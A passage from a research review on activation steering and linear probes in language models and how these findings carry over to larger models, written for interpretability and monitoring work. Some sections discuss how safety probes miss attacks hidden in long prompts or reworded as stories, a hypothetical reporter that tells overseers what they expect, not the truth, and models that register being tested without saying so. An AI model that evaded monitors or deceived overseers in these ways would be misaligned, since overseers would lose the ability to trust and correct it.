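|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 80% | 92% | 60% |
| 95% | 98% | 87% |

A larger model that already gives the matching answer 95% of the time will seem harder to steer toward it, even if its log odds respond as strongly as a smaller model's, because that rate can rise by at most 5 percentage points.

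The length of the push matters too. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that steering vectors had a length of over 10,000 in a Gemma-3 model, about 1,150 in a Qwen-3 model and under 25 in a Llama-3.2 model, although the three models have similar widths. A vector of length 25 could therefore be a large push in one model and a negligible one in another. Researchers can correct for this by making the push a fixed fraction of the activation's length, as Sadeghi and Becker did.

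Even then, testing a single strength can mislead, because the effect typically rises with strength and then falls as steering starts to disrupt the model. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared steering in ordinary chat with steering in tool-use tasks. In all five cases that allowed a comparison, the effect was larger in the tool-use tasks at some strengths and smaller at others. Which of two model sizes shows the larger effect could also depend on the strength tested. Side effects also need to be comparable. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tested 23 methods of controlling two models, and no steering method offered a better trade-off between effect and side effects than a prompt did.

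The best layer to steer depends on the concept. For facts such as a country's capital, Billa could steer Gemma-2-2B only in its late layers, and steering at the middle layer had no effect. Steering refusal works best at much earlier layers.

### A falling effect in Llama 2

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied the same steering method to the chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The models had to choose between refusing a harmful request and complying with it. Ali and colleagues steered each layer in turn and recorded the largest change in how often the model refused. This peak effect fell with size, and they fitted the curve

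y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x),

where x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model.

A curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any three points that fall and level off, so the good fit isn't evidence for this formula. If y is a change in probability, the formula also gives an impossible value of 1.66 for a model with 1 billion parameters. And it doesn't predict that steering will stop working in very large models, since y never falls below 0.081.

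Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" steering because they do more computation after it is applied. The results don't fit this explanation well. Steering had the most effect about 40% of the way through each model, which leaves roughly 19 later layers in the 7B model, 24 in the 13B model and 48 in the 70B model. If the extra computation weakened steering, the biggest drop should have come between 13B and 70B, but nearly all of it came between 7B and 13B.

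The steering vectors may also have been weaker relative to the larger models' activations. Ali and colleagues rescaled each vector to the average length of the differences between paired examples, not to the length of the activations, and left stronger vectors to future work. A ceiling effect could also contribute if the larger models refused more often before steering, leaving less room for an increase. Such a ceiling would help explain why steering toward compliance worked better than steering toward refusal at all three sizes, as the last row of the table above shows. Ali and colleagues similarly suggest that chat training had already brought the models close to maximum refusal.

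Taking each model's best layer can't have produced the decline, since it favors models with more layers.

### Level and rising effects

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show how the choice of measurement can create a trend with model size. They steered Qwen3 models toward concepts such as Paris, using a fixed layer and vectors at their original lengths, and measured the probability of the concept's first token. The effect grew steadily from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the vector's length varied between 12% and 27% of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size, so the relative strength of the steering differed between models.

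They then set the size of the push to a fixed fraction of the activation's length, chose the layer and strength using one set of concepts, and tested on another. They also changed the score to measure how much the push raised the probability of words related to Paris relative to words related to a contrasting concept, Tokyo. The table shows the results for three model families on a logarithmic scale.

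| Family | Under 2B | 3–4B | 8–9B | 14B | 27B or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 9.4 (0.6B), 17.2 (1.7B) | 6.9 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 4.9 (32B) |
| Llama 3 | 11.0 (1B) | 13.1 | 11.0 | – | 4.5 (70B) |
| Gemma 2 | – | – | 21.0 | – | 22.9 (27B) |

Across the Qwen3 models up to 14B, the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. This interval reflects only the variation between concepts, so it is too narrow for a conclusion about model size in general. A regression on the five averages in the table, which accounts for variation between models, gives an interval of about −3.7 to 4.3, so the data are compatible with a substantial rise or fall.

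The low values for the 32B and 70B models don't establish a decline either, because Wu and colleagues tried fewer layers and strengths in the largest models and may have missed the best settings. The results do show that steering still works at these sizes. *CircuitSteer* (2026) likewise applied a steering method from smaller models to a 27B Qwen model with the same settings, and could still control toxic output.

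Billa found that steering effects increased with model size across five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, and the average change in the target word's probability rose from 0.011 to 0.037. Billa kept the vectors and scores in their original units, so the comparison has the problems described above.

Capability may also explain part of this increase. Billa applied the logit lens at each layer and counted how often it gave the correct next word. Steering could usually change the concepts that scored well on this test (rank correlations of 0.86–0.91 in five models). But the test also depends on whether the model knows the answer. A small model that hasn't learned which continent a country is in has little for a steering vector to act on. The number of steerable concepts stopped growing between 2.8 and 6.9 billion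 parameters, so the increase looks more like models meeting a minimum requirement than a steady gain.

### What makes a behavior steerable

Within a single model, some behaviors are much easier to steer than others. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated why, testing Llama-2-7B-chat on 36 sets of questions about behaviors and attitudes. Steering shifted the answers in the intended direction on average, but about a third of individual answers moved the wrong way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviors.

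Two properties of the activations predicted success. The first was how closely the differences between matching and nonmatching answers agreed in direction, which is similar to parallelism but compares individual examples instead of contexts. The second was how well the two classes separated along the steering direction, measured as

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(variance⁺ + variance⁻)).

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) points out that a linear probe can separate the classes well even when d′ is low, as in the toy example with a second feature.

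Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to contradict this. They tested 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, from personality traits to imitations of public figures, and found no relation between separation and steering success (r = −0.045). If the true correlation were above about 0.25, a test of 50 behaviors would be unlikely to give this result, so chance alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

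The two studies measured different things, however. Bas and Novak describe their measure of separation inconsistently, as a distance between activations in one place and a difference in trait scores in another, but they did not divide it by the scatter in either case. Suppose one behavior has averages 4 units apart with a standard deviation of 4, and another has averages 2 units apart with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first has the larger raw distance, but its d′ is 1, against 4 for the second. They also measured success differently, by how strongly the steered text expressed the trait rather than how much steering had changed that expression, so a trait the model expresses even without steering would score well.

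One of their results illustrates the problem with raw distances. When they computed a vector from more examples, the distance between the averages shrank, but steering improved. With few examples, random error makes the vector longer without making its direction more accurate.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, returned to a measure that accounts for scatter, the squared distance between the class averages divided by the total variance within the classes. This ratio predicted steerability in all six models they tested, with correlations of 0.69–0.82 across 38 datasets and many layers. The correlation was still 0.74 when they controlled for either the dataset or the layer. In synthetic data with a known concept direction, the ratio tracked how well the difference in means recovered that direction (rank correlation 0.91). These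 results support the idea that steering fails when the vector points the wrong way, although the evidence from real models is only correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions.

Differences in steering strength could account for part of these correlations. Braun and colleagues added each vector at its original length, and averaging produces a shorter vector when the individual differences point in different directions. If those differences all have length 1, their average has a length of about 0.8 when their average cosine with each other is 0.64, and about 0.4 when it is 0.16, so the same λ adds a vector half as long in the second case. Behaviors with consistent differences would then seem easier to steer even if the models responded equally to vectors of equal length. Repeating the analysis with vectors of equal relative length would show how much of the correlation remains.

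It is unclear whether such predictors work better in larger models. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that, at layer 20, the geometry of sparse-autoencoder features predicted steerability better in Gemma-2-9B (rank correlation −0.55) than in Gemma-2-2B (−0.29). But layer 20 is about halfway through the larger model and more than three-quarters of the way through the smaller one. The study also found stronger relations in earlier layers, so depth may explain some of the difference. Bhattarai and Alhanai's correlations were slightly lower in the larger Qwen 3 and Llama models than in the smaller ones, and almost the same in the two Gemma 3 models.

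Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. Behaviors that were easy to steer in Llama-2-7B-chat tended to be easy to steer in Qwen-1.5-14B-chat too, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across 40 datasets. Size could still matter, because behaviors can have the same ranking in two models even if steering has twice the effect in one of them. But since steerability varies by dataset, a comparison of model sizes based on one behavior, such as refusal, may not hold for others.

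### Whether the push acts through the concept

A steering vector can change an answer without acting through the concept it is supposed to represent. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this by having a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model translate English words into Spanish. They shuffled the answers in each model's examples to make the task unclear, then tried to restore the correct answer by changing the activation at one layer.

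The table shows how much each change favored the correct answer. A score of 1 means the change favored it as much as replacing the activations at that layer and all later layers with those from a prompt with correct examples did.

| Change at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Add the task's steering vector | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Add another task-related direction of the same length | 0.61 to 0.67 | −0.32 to 0.09 |
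| Add a random direction of the same length | 0.18 | −0.32 to 0.09 |
| Add the task's vector, shortened to a natural length | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Insert the activation from the correct prompt | 0.01 | −0.02 |

Only the task's own vector worked in Llama, but other task-related directions worked at least as well in Qwen, so Qwen's response wasn't specific to the past tense. The two models did different tasks, which may explain the difference. Comparisons of model size would also need to test other directions as a control, because a larger effect might only mean that a model is easier to disturb.

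In Qwen, the effective vectors were also 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations for the correct and shuffled prompts, and in Llama they were 26 times as long. Vectors scaled down to that typical length had almost no effect, so successful steering doesn't show that the model normally does the task by moving along that direction at that layer.

Shih and colleagues also describe stronger evidence, from a model they trained to track a changing state and write it down after every move. They edited the model's internal representation of one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after control edits of the same kind. The correct answer after an edit depended on the next move, so the edits couldn't have produced this result simply by making one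 answer more likely.

### Should abstract directions be easier to steer?

If a model represents a concept more abstractly, one steering vector should fail in fewer contexts, because the concept's directions in different contexts are more similar. Suppose a concept has a separate direction in each of many contexts, all of the same length, and any two have a cosine of α. The average of these directions then has a cosine of about √α with each one. If α is 0.25, steering along the average is half as effective in each context as steering by the same amount along that context's own direction. If α is 0.81, it is 90% as effective.

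This argument assumes that the model responds equally strongly in every case, but even a direction that is identical in every context could have no effect on later layers. A direction specific to one context can also work better in that context than a general one. Ying and colleagues found that domain-specific truth directions steered factual answers better than the general truth direction.

Across behaviors within one model, the link between consistent differences and steerability supports the argument. Whether the link also holds across model sizes is unknown, because none of these studies measured both parallelism and steering in several sizes of the same model. The closest evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, who computed vectors with ordinary prompts and applied them to prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Steerability in the two settings had a rank correlation of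 0.89 in the 7B Llama model but only 0.69 in the 14B Qwen model. The larger model's vectors transferred less reliably to the changed prompts, though the two models differ in much more than size.

Marks and Tegmark's causal tests on truth gave mixed results between 13 and 70 billion parameters. Overall, the evidence doesn't show that concept directions become easier to steer as models grow, or that they become harder to steer when the pushes are comparable. A direct test would take vectors from one set of contexts, apply them in others at several strengths relative to the activations, and compare them with unrelated vectors of the same length. If the larger models in a family also had higher parallelism, this test would show whether their greater abstraction made steering more reliable.

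## What present findings allow us to infer about stronger models

People who want to monitor future models need to know which of these findings will still hold. Most models tested so far have no more than about 70 billion parameters, and the few much larger ones appear mainly in studies of lie detection. Companies rarely release the weights of their strongest models, so outside researchers usually can't probe them. Any conclusion about those models is therefore an extrapolation, and how risky it is depends on whether one extrapolates a concept direction, the method for finding it, the finding that it exists, or a measured accuracy.

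### What could carry over

A direction is the hardest of these to reuse, because researchers need activations from both models to map it between them. The main exception is a model trained further from the same base, in which a truth direction can persist.

Training a probe on a new model requires only that model's activations and suitable labels. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained the same two kinds of probe on 20 base models from five families, but each model needed its own probe. Suitable labels can be harder to get than activations, since researchers have to relabel data on deception according to what each model has learned.

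Before we can infer that a concept will also have a shared direction in stronger models, we need either a reason why training should produce one or evidence from many different kinds of model. Size alone isn't enough to predict this, since training on dialogues reversed the sign of transfer between affirmative and negated statements without changing the models' size.

A probe's measured accuracy depends on the most conditions to carry over to a stronger model, because the inputs must also stay similar and the threshold must still fit. It may not carry over even within one model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, in which the request sat among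 whole code repositories. The table shows how often each probe missed an attack and how often it flagged a harmless long prompt.

| Probe | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention (learns which tokens to weight) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
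| Attention within windows of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The probe in the first row failed because it averages the token scores, and a request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes only one part in 9,000 to the average. The second probe learns its weights the same way and differs only in how it combines the token scores, so the linear direction still responded to the attacks. But a maximum over many tokens is more likely to be high by chance, and this probe also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

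The probe with short windows largely solved the problem without training on long prompts, and the findings helped Google deploy probes in Gemini. The probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Forecasting a probe's accuracy on the next model therefore also requires forecasting how people will use that model.

### The optimistic argument and the sceptical one

An optimist about stronger models can argue as follows:

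1. Knowing whether a statement is true or a request is harmful helps predict text, so capable models will represent these concepts.
2. Training tends to give such concepts consistent directions.
3. Among the models tested, larger ones often make concepts easier to decode, and for grammar the directions also transfer more widely.
4. Stronger models learn from similar data by similar methods.

Stronger models should then have concept directions that are at least as clear and general as those in today's models. The partial convergence between models' representations gives this some support, although two models can represent the same inputs as similar without having the same concept directions.

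A sceptic can accept much of this and still doubt that probes will be useful:

1. Researchers can check a truth probe only on statements whose truth people can establish.
2. Several different features could produce the same scores on all those statements.
3. People most want the probe for statements they can't check, where those features may disagree.

High accuracy on checkable statements is then weak evidence that a truth probe will work in its intended use, whatever the model's size. The sceptic can add that trends with size, including those for steering, are mixed, and that chat training can make a truth probe transfer less well to sycophantic lies.

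The two arguments are compatible, because one is about whether a general truth direction exists and the other is about whether anyone could tell that they had found it. The disagreement is about how a probe trained on statements people can check behaves on statements they can't. Larger models help only if they make the intended feature easier to distinguish from competing features, and scores on ordinary test data that rise with model size don't show that they do.

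### How much a few sizes can show

Many of the trends come from comparing three sizes of one model family. Three scores can be ordered in six ways, so if size had no effect, they would rise steadily with size one time in six. If a researcher would also have reported a steady fall, the chance of finding a trend is one in three. A study of four unrelated concepts at three sizes would have a 52% chance of finding at least one whose score rises steadily, even if size had no effect. With seven sizes, the chance of a steady rise for a single concept is one in 5,040.

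A large test set measures one 7-billion-parameter model precisely, but it doesn't show how much another model of the same size would differ because of its data or training.

Evaluation awareness shows how such a trend can break. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* presented its power law as a way to forecast evaluation awareness in larger models, but it covered most families at only one or two sizes. It also measured the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.3, which usually ranks ordinary use above tests, scored the same as a probe with 0.7.

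In Manek's retest, the scores of the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models rose with size, as predicted. A straight line fitted to those scores against the logarithm of size predicts an AUROC of 0.84 for the 7B model, which scored 0.690. In Gemma 2, where the AUROC fell with size, a line through the 2B and 9B scores predicts 0.590 for the 27B model, which scored 0.586. One accurate forecast and one bad one are too little evidence to judge the method, but they show that we can't assume a trend in one model family will hold in another.

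Parameter count may also be the wrong scale for predicting how a stronger model represents concepts. Measured capability seemed to matter more than size in the studies of negation and lie detection, so a forecast would be better if it included capability as well.

### Truth or what people believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, contains a well-known version of the sceptic's worry. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and also make the camera show a false picture. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering.

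The owners want a second part, the reporter, to answer whether the diamond is still there, but they can train it only on cases simple enough for people to judge. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's own representation of the vault into an answer. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

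The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers whenever people judge correctly, so training does not favor the direct translator, which is the honest reporter. When people make mistakes, training favors the simulator. If people label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong, the direct translator matches 98% of the labels and the simulator matches all of them. Their answers differ most clearly when a plan is too sophisticated for people to follow, and in those cases the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

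A truth probe computes only one weighted sum of a model's activations, which is too simple to simulate a person's reasoning. It can therefore track what a person would judge to be true, rather than what is true, only if the model already represents that likely judgment in a form the probe can read. This is plausible for a language model, since what people believe often predicts their next words better than what is true.

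A probe meant to detect truth may instead detect human opinion, and this problem may get worse as models become more capable. A weak model represents few facts that people don't know, so its best estimate of the truth rarely differs from its best estimate of human opinion. A stronger model may represent both precisely, and they will differ more often. The probe's score on human-labelled data would stay high or even rise as this happened.

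Christiano and colleagues call it unclear whether gradient descent would find the simulator or a reporter that translates directly, and they look for methods that work even in the worst case. They also think it plausible at first sight that direct translation is the most natural solution. A linear probe might favor truth for a similar reason, if truth has a stronger and more consistent direction than human belief.

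Whether a probe tracks truth or only human opinion is partly testable. Common misconceptions can help distinguish truth from popular belief, as long as the model has the right answer, but they can't distinguish truth from expert belief. Calculations that a computer can check but experts tend to guess wrongly could help with that. If a probe's outputs matched the computed answers rather than the experts' guesses, it would be tracking more than human opinion, at least in that domain.

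### Clearer concepts, then unfamiliar ones

Optimists and sceptics might both be right at different levels of capability. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, summarises the views of Olah, who then led interpretability research at OpenAI. In Olah's view, very simple models, such as a regression with a few coefficients, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need clearly. As capacity grows further, the concepts become crisper and more like human ones. Beyond roughly human-level performance, they stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

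Olah commented that the post was a fairly accurate account. He expected the later concepts to be extremely useful to anyone who could learn them, but increasingly hard to understand.

The evidence was thin. Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Daniel Filan objected in a later review that recognizable concepts in image classifiers are weak evidence when nobody understands how the network builds them. He added that a system can use simple concepts that are hard to recover from its internals, as neuroscientists struggle to find ordinary human concepts in the brain's wiring.

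In 2023, the trend seemed not to continue. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people images that strongly or weakly activated one unit of a network, then asked them which of two new images activated it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models.

With real images as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models and larger datasets didn't help, and the newest designs did worse than GoogLeNet. The study starts with GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, where Olah's comparison ended, so it doesn't contradict the improvement over AlexNet. Its largest model had only 89 million parameters. It also tested single units, but a concept can have a clear direction even if every unit responds to a mixture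 of things.

Newer work suggests that the networks' design and the tools used to study them had obscured the result. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on these networks, describes retraining InceptionV1 with several architectural improvements. With no change in size or data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly legible. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main function, and he reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

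These figures come from an informal essay and depend on what counts as a single job. Better tools explain part of the difference from the 1.7% of neurons that an OpenAI project found interpretable in 2023. If the figures are right, however, a model's interpretability depends less on its size than either Olah's picture or the 2023 result implied.

Cammarata's account of what changes with size matters more for abstraction. Small versions of the network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while large versions had separate neurons for specific cars. Suppose a model similarly divides harmful requests into 50 specific kinds. A probe trained on all 50 can score well by adding them up, but a 51st kind might not affect it at all. The probe would then fail to generalize even though each concept was perfectly clear to a person.

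Trained probes are also still useful when individual neurons are easy to interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

These findings don't test the last part of the curve. Olah guessed that AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human Go players, must have concepts that human players lack, and he hoped that people could understand them with effort. A probe finds only concepts that someone can label. If a model relied mainly on concepts that people don't have, probes for familiar ones could still score well while missing much of what drives its behavior.

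### Reports from inside the strongest models

AI companies can look inside models that outsiders can't, and their reports show why it has become more pressing to know how stronger models represent concepts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks and toward safety work that should help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors have to rely more on activations when models write down less of their reasoning.

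*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, from ambitious reverse-engineering toward problems the team could solve directly. Both decisions reflect judgments about which research is productive, so they are only indirect evidence about how stronger models represent concepts.

More direct evidence comes from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The method worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Before Opus 4.6 was released, the method revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but didn't write this in its output. The researchers checked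 these cases with other methods.

The same method worked on three models of increasing strength, with new training for each. It uses copies of the model to produce and read descriptions of its activations. Because these copies are full language models, they can use information that no linear probe could read. Their success shows that a strong model's activations hold information people can understand, but it does not show whether any one concept has a shared direction.

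### Forecasting a larger model before probing it

In a fair test, researchers would use only small models to choose the data, the type of probe, the rule for picking a layer and the score. Before measuring larger open-weight models, they would write down a forecast for them, along with a simple rival forecast such as "no change".

Wu and Wei built six datasets, each with up to a million labels, from pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, a true statement says that someone served in the United States Army, and its false partner says the Marine Corps. They measured the error E = 1 − AUROC, fitted its trend on the smaller models in a family, and recorded a prediction for the next larger model before measuring it.

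With N for billions of parameters and D for the number of labels, their main formula is

E(N, D) = A·N^(−α) + (0.5 − A·N^(−α)) · B / (B + D√N).

The term A·N^(−α) is the lowest error a model of size N can reach. The rest of the formula starts as the gap between that minimum and the error from guessing, and it shrinks as labels are added, faster in larger models. For truth in Qwen2.5, A is 0.15, α is 0.22 and B is 3,400 with the more complex of the two probes, which reads every layer and token. The table shows the errors the formula gives with these values.

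| Qwen2.5 model | 1,000 labels | 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.32 | 0.098 |
| 14B | 0.28 | 0.084 |
| 32B | 0.23 | 0.070 |
| 72B | 0.18 | 0.059 |

Across tasks and families, the forecasts were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. The formula adds useful information with 1,000 labels, where each step in the table lowers the error by 0.04–0.05. With a million labels, each step lowers it by less than 0.02, so a forecast of no change would do about as well by this standard. When either more labels or a larger model would be clearly cheaper, the formula identified the cheaper option 73% of the time, compared with 38% and 44% for two older scaling laws.

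The forecasts work within a model family and for the next size up. Doubling the size multiplied the error on truth by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 but by 0.93 in Ministral-3. At those rates, a tenfold increase in size would cut the error by 60% in Qwen3.5 and 21% in Ministral-3. Forecasting the large models in a new family therefore requires results from several of its small ones. OLMo-3 contributed only two sizes, too few to test the fit, because a line can be drawn through any two points.

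The six tasks also overlap. The sycophancy examples reuse the truth pairs, with a user making the claim and an assistant agreeing, so a probe succeeds by detecting whether the claim is false. The jailbreak and prompt-injection examples reuse pairs from the general harm task.

Wu and Wei trained and tested each probe on the same kind of data. Larger models have learned more of the facts stated in that data, which would lower the probe's error even if truth had a separate direction for every topic. The results can reasonably be used to forecast how well a probe will decode a concept from the next model in a family, but not how abstractly that model will represent the concept.

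Researchers could use the same data to test whether small models can be used to forecast how well probes transfer between relations in a larger model. The truth statements cover 37 relations, from birthplaces to political parties, so researchers could train probes on some relations and test them on others, using only facts that every model gets right. They could measure parallelism and the separation between classes in the small models, forecast both for a larger one, and check whether the forecast of transfer between relations holds up as well as the forecast of accuracy did.
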